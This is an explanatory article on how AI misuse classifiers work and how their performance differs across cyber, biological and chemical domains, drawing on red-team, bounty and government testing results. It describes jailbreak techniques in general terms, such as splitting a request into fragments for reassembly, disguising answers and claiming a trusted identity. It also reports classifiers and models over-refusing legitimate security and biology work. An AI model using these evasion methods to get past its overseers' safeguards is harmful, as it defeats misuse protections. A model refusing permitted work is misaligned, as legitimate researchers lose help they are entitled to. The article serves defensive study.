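# Why the same safeguard performs differently in cyber, biological and chemical misuse

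## How a misuse classifier works

Companies that offer large language models to the public use automated filters to keep the models from helping people carry out attacks. Such a filter, called a classifier, is a second AI system that reads a user's request, the model's answer or both and decides whether to let the exchange through. It is usually smaller than the model it guards. Developers also ban accounts, check who their customers are and train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. But users keep finding wordings that get past this training, and developers rely heavily on classifiers for the most dangerous subjects.

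Those subjects fall into three domains. Cyber misuse covers attacks on computer systems, such as writing ransomware or turning a software flaw into a working break-in. Biological misuse means getting help to make, alter or spread a disease-causing agent. Chemical misuse means getting help to obtain, purify or produce poisons such as mustard gas. Developers often group biology and chemistry with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN and write one set of rules for all four. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cyber, biology and chemistry. The system hands higher-risk requests in these areas to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The basic design is the same in every domain, but it misses more misuse in one and blocks more innocent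 work in another.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Engineers first write down, in ordinary language, what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, while OpenAI works from what it calls a threat taxonomy. Anthropic's public summary of its method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The technical paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), has a fuller sample for chemical weapons, which lists high-school chemistry and common medications as permitted and the purification of restricted chemicals as forbidden. Without a list of what is permitted, a classifier tends to learn that any mention of chemistry is suspect.

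The engineers then have a language model turn the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which its developers trained to assist but never to refuse. It wrote requests across all the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filtered out any refusals. To vary the examples, the team translated them into other languages, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known attacks. They also gave a model descriptions of existing attack techniques and had it invent new ones. Finally, they added innocent conversations from contractors and trained an ordinary language model on the combined set solely to score exchanges for harm.

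Because every later step is based on the written rules, engineers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and rerunning the process. This is the method's main attraction, and it is why one might hope to extend it from chemistry to biology and cyber without much redesign.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A trained classifier gives each exchange a score, in effect a probability that the exchange is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system acts on anything above it. An exchange that scores 0.6 sets off the classifier if the threshold is 0.5 but goes through if the threshold is 0.7.

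Two rates describe how well a classifier works. The true positive rate is the share it catches of the exchanges that its rules cover. If it catches 95 of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent, the rate is 95%, and the five it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. If it flags one chemistry homework question in a thousand, the rate is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Only a better classifier, with better rules or training data, can raise the true positive rate without raising the false positive rate.

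The false positive rate looks small in most published work, and it has to be, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the rules cover 100 of every million exchanges. A classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of them and also flags about 1,000 innocent exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 10,000 innocent exchanges. These figures are invented, but the imbalance appears wherever attackers are a tiny part of the traffic.

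Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying under fixed ceilings for false alarms. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the ceiling was 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's rate. On single questions from WildChat, and on a test set of harmless prompts that look harmful, they allowed up to 5%. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

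Developers sometimes deliberately accept false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request for help with an ordinary bug may fall within this margin if, for example, the code handles passwords. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further for biology, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

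Anthropic counts harmless requests inside the safety margin as deliberate false positives. It does not count a virologist's legitimate research question that falls under the rules for dual-use work, meaning work that can serve both good and harmful ends, because the classifier has followed its rules. The virologist still gets no answer from the stronger model. The false positive rate can therefore be low even when the classifier blocks a lot of legitimate research, and how much it blocks depends on which requests the rules cover.

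### Anthropic's two versions

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers used two separate filters. One read the user's input before the model answered. The other read the output as the model produced it, and after every token (a word or a piece of one) it estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. As soon as that estimate crossed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. Because the system could not undo that decision, Sharma and colleagues changed how they scored the output filter during training. They first scored its prediction at each token by itself, then gradually shifted to scoring its highest prediction so far. Both filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Sonnet.

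Checking the user's request and the model's answer separately let some attacks through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of them. In one, the attacker scattered fragments of a request through innocent-looking material and had the model reassemble them. In the other, the model gave its answer in disguised terms that looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question. Both give the attacker less capable help, because a model gets worse at its task when it has to work in disguise. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between those two scores worried the team because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

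The team addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked when it kept reading as the answer came in. But it was a bigger model than the old output filter, and it increased the compute used for filtering by half.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. Because a first-stage flag leads only to a closer look, the team could set that stage to flag generously without annoying users. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage accounted for roughly 77% of the two-stage system's computation because it had to run on every exchange.

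So they replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This takes very little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs some 8 billion, about twenty thousand times as many. In earlier experiments on reusing a model's own computations, Anthropic had found that a method adding a single layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a standalone classifier that required about 25% extra computation.

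Training a probe to work mid-sentence needs care because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful and a harmless exchange can start with the same harmless text. A naive training method pushes the probe's score towards one half throughout that shared opening. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger it.

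In the final system, the probe runs on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combined score works better than either component alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe also flagged more innocent scientific requests than the external classifier did. This would be a serious fault if the probe refused requests outright, but it is tolerable because the probe only escalates them.

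| System | How it reads an exchange | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Input and output apart | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Answer together with its request | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | Probe first, classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 |

The table gives the measurements of Cunningham and colleagues, with the older filters' computing use set at 100. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1% of what the guarded model itself uses for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Testers found serious bypasses in it less often than in any of the other three systems. However, all four systems used CBRN rules, and the testers attacked them with CBRN questions. The reduction in computing should carry over to cyber because it comes from how the system is built, but these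 experiments did not test whether the accuracy would too.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage checks only whether the content has to do with biology. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, describes this stage as a fast classifier. If the content is about biology, it goes to a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. This second model classifies the response under the biological threat taxonomy, if any category applies, and that determines whether the user may see it. The categories range from outright weapons work, through hands-on help that could serve medicine or an attacker, to general explanation. The two stages cover user messages, calls to outside tools and the model's final output.

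OpenAI published accuracy figures for both tiers, measured on the same monitors for an earlier product. The topic classifier had a recall (true positive rate) of 96.0% and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI had filled the reasoning monitor's test set with borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably does better on everyday traffic. OpenAI says it favoured recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

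A conversation that the first tier fails to recognise as biology never reaches the second. The whole system can therefore catch at most about 96% of dangerous conversations, unless they are easier to recognise than the rest. Anthropic's cascade has a similar limit, set by where the engineers put the first threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first layer detects a subject, while theirs looks for attempts to get round the safeguards. Filtering by subject works better for biology than for cyber. Biology makes up a small and fairly recognisable part of what people ask a general chatbot, so a subject filter can let most traffic through. On a coding assistant, nearly every conversation is about software, so a subject filter would send almost everything to the second layer, which uses more compute.

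OpenAI's later systems treat cyber separately. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a cyber threat taxonomy with its own conversation monitor and enforcement against individual users. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. This addition brought the two companies' designs closer together.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to block. The system withholds the answer, or breaks it off partway.

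Fallback is a softer response, in which the system passes the flagged request to a weaker model to answer. At its launch Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August 2026 its flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Business customers and developers may prefer a plain refusal, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Fable 5 can work either way. Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a nurse with an innocent question about a lab result still gets a competent reply. It protects against misuse only to the extent that the second model is weaker at the dangerous task, which varies by domain even within one product. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, again a probe followed by a second model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that requests to Opus 5 for exploits or penetration attacks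 set off a fallback, while questions about biology and chemistry do not. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in those two subjects.

The slowest response is to review the account. OpenAI scans GPT-5 conversations with automated tools and human experts in biological threats, bans users who try to build a weapon and may notify the police in extreme cases. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find attacks that the live ones missed. An account's history can also change how the model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

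### Three meanings of "performs differently"

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a role-playing story. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which typically reach only into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which allow a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which allow a whole class of harmful behaviours.

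Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. In a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. The same behaviour today gives none, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

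With these terms in hand, the cost of running a classifier in any domain comes to a rough sum:

(harmful requests × miss rate × harm per miss) + (harmless requests × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm)

When people say that a safeguard "works worse" in one domain, they may mean that it misses more, that it raises more false alarms or that each miss does more damage. A developer can move the threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. After a reported bypass in June 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier to close it and acknowledged that the new version flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. The damage from each miss depends on factors outside the classifier: what the model can do, what else is available to the attacker and how much more work it takes to turn an answer into an attack.

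That last factor explains why CBRN work has concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed and correct help at nearly every step, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their simple model, an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They concede that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. But the model illustrates how a filter that misses many single questions can still spoil a long project, though it gives little protection where one answer is enough to do damage.

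### Which parts carry over between domains

Most parts of a misuse classifier do not depend on the subject. The process that turns rules into training examples, the two-stage screening, the probe, the token-by-token scoring and the fallback switch would all work the same way with a constitution about tax fraud. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with extra coverage (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

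The engineers have to redo everything that depends on knowing the subject. They write new rules, generate new training data, choose new test questions and decide how large a safety margin the domain warrants. The work takes time. To narrow Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, then checked that it still caught what it should.

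The rules alone can change a classifier's error rates considerably. Using their improved method with a constitution for chemical weapons only, Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. Using the same method and architecture with a constitution for CBRN as a whole, they reported a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The second figure is more than four times the first, though the two are not perfectly comparable.

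## What has been measured in each domain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. To test safeguards, its staff look for a universal jailbreak and record how much expert time it takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the clearest evidence that the same model can be well defended in one domain and poorly defended in another.

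### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's best-known figures cover only biology. Its experts attacked two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first, and more than 7 hours to develop a new jailbreak for the second, about forty times the effort. The second system was better defended in that it took longer to break, but the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

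The forty-fold figure is uncertain because it rests on one test of each system, and a lucky first idea could shorten either time considerably. AISI does not name the systems, so the gap may reflect a difference between two companies as much as progress over six months. AISI also warns that it measured whether the model complied, not whether the answers were correct or a novice could have used them.

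AISI saw much less progress in safeguards outside biology. Its experts needed far less time to find a jailbreak for non-biological requests than for biological ones on the same model. Safeguard coverage was uneven even within a single category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

AISI offers two explanations. One is that developers may put more effort into some categories of request, for example by building an extra monitoring model for only one of them. The other is that some categories have fewer benign applications, so developers can block them broadly without affecting many legitimate users. If only effort matters, cyber safeguards should catch up once companies put as much effort into them, but if benign applications matter too, those safeguards can catch up only by blocking more legitimate work.

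AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor has not improved as much as the model. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so we cannot tell from this result whether the link is equally weak in biology and in cyber. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much a developer invests in building and testing its defences.

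### Attacks on biological and chemical safeguards

Cunningham and colleagues gave outside testers eight CBRN questions and offered a bounty for attacks that got them answered despite Anthropic's 2026 CBRN classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions.

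Anthropic's previous design, with separate filters for input and output, did worse. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of these got answers to every question, after an average of 27 hours' work. The rate per attempt fell by almost three quarters between the two designs, but the newer design's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the bounty's terms partway through the series.

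Attackers more skilled than a bounty's participants may do better. The team tested an earlier two-stage version of the system, and again no participant found an attack that answered all eight questions. Expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

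OpenAI's two biology monitors had recall of 96.0% and 83.8% on fixed sets of conversations. These figures don't measure how well the monitors detect attacks adapted to evade them.

SecureBio, an outside group, has tested OpenAI's newer models with their safeguards running. Its test set, BioTIER, separates requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%, so part of the gain came from refusing more requests of both kinds. Astra still answered about a sixth of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of those answers may have been fairly safe, since SecureBio's earlier assessment noted that the risk varied a good deal between answers.

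None of these tests measures chemistry separately. Cunningham and colleagues pooled it with the other CBRN subjects in their eight questions, AISI timed its experts on biology, and BioTIER is also about biology. These figures therefore don't show whether chemical safeguards are as strong as biological ones or weaker.

### Attacks on cyber safeguards

AISI's comparison covers models released up to October 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI deployed their strongest cyber classifiers. The cyber results from 2026 are much better than one would expect from that comparison.

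SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them. ExploitBench, a harder set of tasks, asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Because the flag usually came after work had begun, an attacker might still get something useful from a flagged session.

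A flagged request can still get some help, because the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, can do part of the work. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 reached 40% of ExploitBench's milestones, compared with 78% for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the extra classifiers.

Anthropic then tested the safeguards against an automated attacker that tried to get round them. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could back up and try again whenever the system blocked it. SC Media reports that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

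Human testers also had some success jailbreaking Fable 5. The model went through internal red-teaming and an external bounty, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. SC Media reports a handful of successful jailbreaks over those hours. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The bypass that led it to retrain the cyber classifier became known in June 2026, the month of the launch. Users of a popular product together spend 1,000 hours with it almost immediately, and a few of them will be trying to break it.

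OpenAI has made similar gains in cyber but describes them less precisely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because this is a count of blocks, it could rise tenfold because the safeguards catch more attacks, block more ordinary security work, or both. OpenAI calls the approach more conservative and acknowledges that it creates friction for benign users.

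OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the search. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. The search found new ones that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much of the model's ability survives it.

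### One model tested in two domains

Just before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card that followed also gives refusal rates for biology, from the same kind of test on the same models. Attacker models wrote prompts designed to get past GPT models, and OpenAI then ran the prompts with its classifiers switched off, so the results reflect only the model's own training.

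| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% | 87.5% |

The domain in which a model refuses best varies from model to model, so subject matter alone doesn't determine how well a model refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks far more often in cyber than in biology. Astra did better in biology than in cyber, by more than sampling error would explain. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, did about equally well in severe biology and in cyber. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model, did better in cyber, as GPT-5.6 Sol had.

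The two older models scored very low in biology in large part because OpenAI chose prompts that could break earlier models. OpenAI cautions that the results do not represent ordinary traffic. It also ran a broader biology test, with prompts drawn from real use, red-teaming and synthetic data. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe requests in the broader test, but scored 10% on the prompts chosen to break earlier models.

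This could mean that Astra had only learned to recognise this style of attack. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that had not been used to produce the training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns. Some of Luna's high scores, however, may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

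### Why the figures do not line up

AISI's 7 hours and Anthropic's 1,736 hours measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's classifier is some 250 times stronger. The 7 hours are the time one team needed to succeed, while the 1,736 hours are the total for all testers, most of it spent without success. The nearest equivalent to the 7 hours is the 30 hours that the one high-risk vulnerability took, and even that attack did not get every question answered. AISI's experts also attack leading models for a living, while a bounty draws people of mixed skill.

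The rates are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Testers found 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in Anthropic's CBRN system, while the automated attacker beat Fable 5's cyber safeguards 5.4% of the time, a rate about ten thousand times higher. The CBRN figure is the number of reusable attacks found per prompt, and each attack had to work on most of a list of hard questions. The cyber figure is the share of single tasks the attacker completed. Many of those tasks were easy, and the attacker had hundreds of turns for each one.

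OpenAI's two best-known percentages measure different safeguards in different generations of product. The 83.8% in biology is the recall of a monitor that reads the model's output, while the 91.5% in cyber is the refusal rate of a model with no monitor. A dangerous request has to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor, so neither number is the share of attacks that the whole system stops.

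The attackers also differed in how much they knew about the system. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of Astra drew on the model's private reasoning and the written safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. The private firms could see which layer of the system had blocked them. Testers with this kind of information find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker would, so if they find none, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a bounty that finds none.

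Finally, the developers had not put equal work into the two domains. Anthropic had been refining its CBRN classifiers through several published versions before it launched Fable 5, whose system card lists the cyber classifiers among its new safeguards. A weaker cyber result at that point could mean that the domain is harder, or just that the classifier was newer.

### The closest comparison

AISI's test of one model on biological and non-biological requests is the closest to a controlled comparison. AISI used the same model, testing team and standard for success for both, with the safeguards running as the developer had deployed them. However, "non-biological" covers every other kind of malicious request, so the result doesn't measure cyber misuse specifically. The developer had also probably put more work into biological safeguards, since AISI calls biology one of the most heavily defended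 domains.

OpenAI's refusal rates fill the first gap because they compare cyber and biology directly on the same model. But OpenAI measured them with the classifiers off, using two sets of prompts that were not matched for difficulty. The rates are mainly useful for showing how much the order can change within a year of training. They also fit one reading of AISI's result, that biology's lead may have come mainly from the extra monitoring around the model. OpenAI's older models showed no such lead when training was their only safeguard. This is only suggestive, because AISI's systems are anonymous and may not include OpenAI's.

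Anthropic's automated test is the most informative in cyber because it ran the same attack on two products. The attack succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. The underlying models differ, but the weak correlation AISI found makes it unlikely that capability explains much of the drop. Most of it probably comes from the new classifiers, which supports the view that effort matters a great deal. The test does not show whether cyber protection takes more effort than biological protection of the same strength.

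To compare the domains fairly, a developer would first have to set the same false positive rate for each. Cunningham and colleagues did something like this within CBRN when they set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of ordinary chat, before letting testers attack them. To do the same across domains, a developer would put a biology classifier and a cyber classifier on one model, allow each to block the same share of legitimate work in its own field, and give the same attackers the same number of hours against both.

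## Three views on whether one classifier design can serve every domain

A developer whose cyber safeguards lag behind its biological ones could rewrite the cyber rules and retrain the classifier, start checking who its users are, or decide that judging one exchange at a time was a mistake and spend its money elsewhere. Each choice implies a different explanation of why the domains differ. People who favour one explanation rarely argue directly with the others, and the largest companies act on all three at once, so this section draws the views from research papers, company announcements and what the companies have built.

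### Rewrite the rules for each domain

On this view, one design can serve every domain if engineers give it new rules, training data and a new threshold each time, and the gaps between domains mostly reflect how long and hard developers have worked on each. Few people state this outright, but developers have built systems based on it. Fable 5's fallback covered cyber, biology and chemistry, and according to The Hacker News (2026) it also covered distillation attempts, which are attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. Two months later, Anthropic described its biology and cyber classifiers as similar.

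OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier cyber monitor modelled on the company's biology controls, with a cyber threat taxonomy in place of the biological one. The monitor was for a coding model from February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cyber. On a deliberately hard test set, the second-tier reasoning model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, slightly more than the 83.8% that OpenAI had reported for biology. But only 24.1% of its flags on answers were correct, against 64.7% in biology. Some of that difference may come from the test sets, since precision falls when a set contains fewer harmful examples.

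Later tests favour the view that cyber safeguards were simply newer. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the reasoning model in that first cyber monitor and found six universal jailbreaks. AISI developed another in about ten hours. Seven months later, four private firms found none in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a large, quick improvement suggests that much of the early weakness was fixable.

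Anthropic's experience is similar. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the bypass of June 2026, it took about two weeks to train a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that robustness varied greatly between companies and domains, and that publicly described defences already in use elsewhere could prevent the weaknesses it identified.

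The harder task is to write good rules for cyber, where much legitimate work looks like an attack. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, make the most detailed case that it can be done. Most of the team work at Irregular, a security company. They want developers to ignore what users say about their purpose and judge the technical substance of the request by five properties:

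- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much it could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A developer can turn these ratings into a decision tree. A very strict tree might allow only requests with low potential for harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders, while a more permissive tree would use all five properties.

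Linder and colleagues chose the five properties by having security experts write harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rate them on a longer list of candidates. They then looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but deserved different answers, and dropped any property that did not distinguish them. In one such pair, both users want a program to start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a network device. Three standard ways of classifying attacks put the two requests in the same category. The experts rated the second as riskier because fewer legitimate users would ask for it, it takes more skill, and defenders are less likely to notice the result.

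Current classifiers also appear to leave much of this information unused. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) built 430 tasks from known software flaws and gave ten models three requests for each: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable weapon, on a scale from 1 to 4. A test supported the ratings. At level 4, one model completed 15 of 27 exploits without a proof of concept and 26 with one.

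Yet five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had placed in the two safer levels. The companies' filters accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the seven at separating safe requests from risky ones, scoring 0.724 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a crude policy of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else would have scored 0.733. Someone who trusts in better rules would conclude that developers have not yet seriously tried to separate safe cyber requests from risky ones by their content.

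### Check who is asking

The rival explanation for those blanket refusals is that the developers had no better option. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request to write an exploit for a flaw in a company's network, and ten of them are criminals. A classifier that reads only the request gives all 1,000 the same score, so the developer must either turn away the 990 legitimate testers or help the ten criminals. More training data would not change this, because telling the two groups apart requires information that is not in the request.

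Anthropic applies this reasoning to part of its cyber rules, which sort requests into four categories. It blocks the worst requests, such as those for ransomware, for everyone because they help attackers far more than defenders. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, and would like to allow most low-risk dual-use work. High-risk dual-use work falls between these and includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), exploit development and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Security professionals do these things every day to imitate attackers, and Anthropic says the legitimate case is distinguished by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company therefore expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

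OpenAI reached the same conclusion from a more ordinary example. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a programmer about to fix them or from an intruder who has stolen the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, earlier restrictions hindered people working in good faith. The company responded with a programme that gives verified users more help with risky security work. It also considered the programme urgent because it expected many other cyber-capable models to become widely available soon, including some that anyone can download, and it wanted defenders to have strong tools first.

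The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, broadly agrees. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cyber, and that good screening often has to consider who the user is, what kind of target is involved and whether the model's help would remove a real obstacle for an attacker. A conversation may reveal the target, but it seldom proves anything about the user.

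Attackers can type the same self-description as legitimate users. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried out the same request with another. Saebo and colleagues tested five models with introductions that presented the user as a student, a company's security engineer, a hired penetration tester or a researcher running a benchmark. Three models changed little. When the user claimed to be a student, GPT-5.6 Terra refused only 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead became more restrictive, complying with 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. Both results come from a subset of 50 tasks, but they show why advocates of this view want developers to verify identity rather than just ask about it.

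The argument extends to biology. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it expects to open up through verified access. OpenAI had already conceded in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of trouble. It now asks applicants about their organisation and intended use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* presents this as a way to tell credible life scientists from people with no legitimate scientific need.

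If this view is right, any classifier is limited in how well it can do alone, and the limit is lowest in domains where attackers and defenders most often ask for the same things. A developer could still use the same classifier and identity check in every domain, relying on the identity check more in some than in others.

### Look beyond the single exchange

The first two groups assume that a classifier should judge a request and its answer. A third group of researchers and developers doubts this for two separate reasons.

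One is that harm can build up over many exchanges. OpenAI studied serious cyberattacks and concluded that the risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". It means sustained efforts, often with custom tools, rather than a single phishing email or an opportunistic theft. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore kept a running record of each account's risk, gave strikes for suspicious activity and had experts review serious cases. Linder and colleagues accept the point, although their own framework rates one request at a time. They call rating single requests necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can spread a dangerous task over requests that each contribute little.

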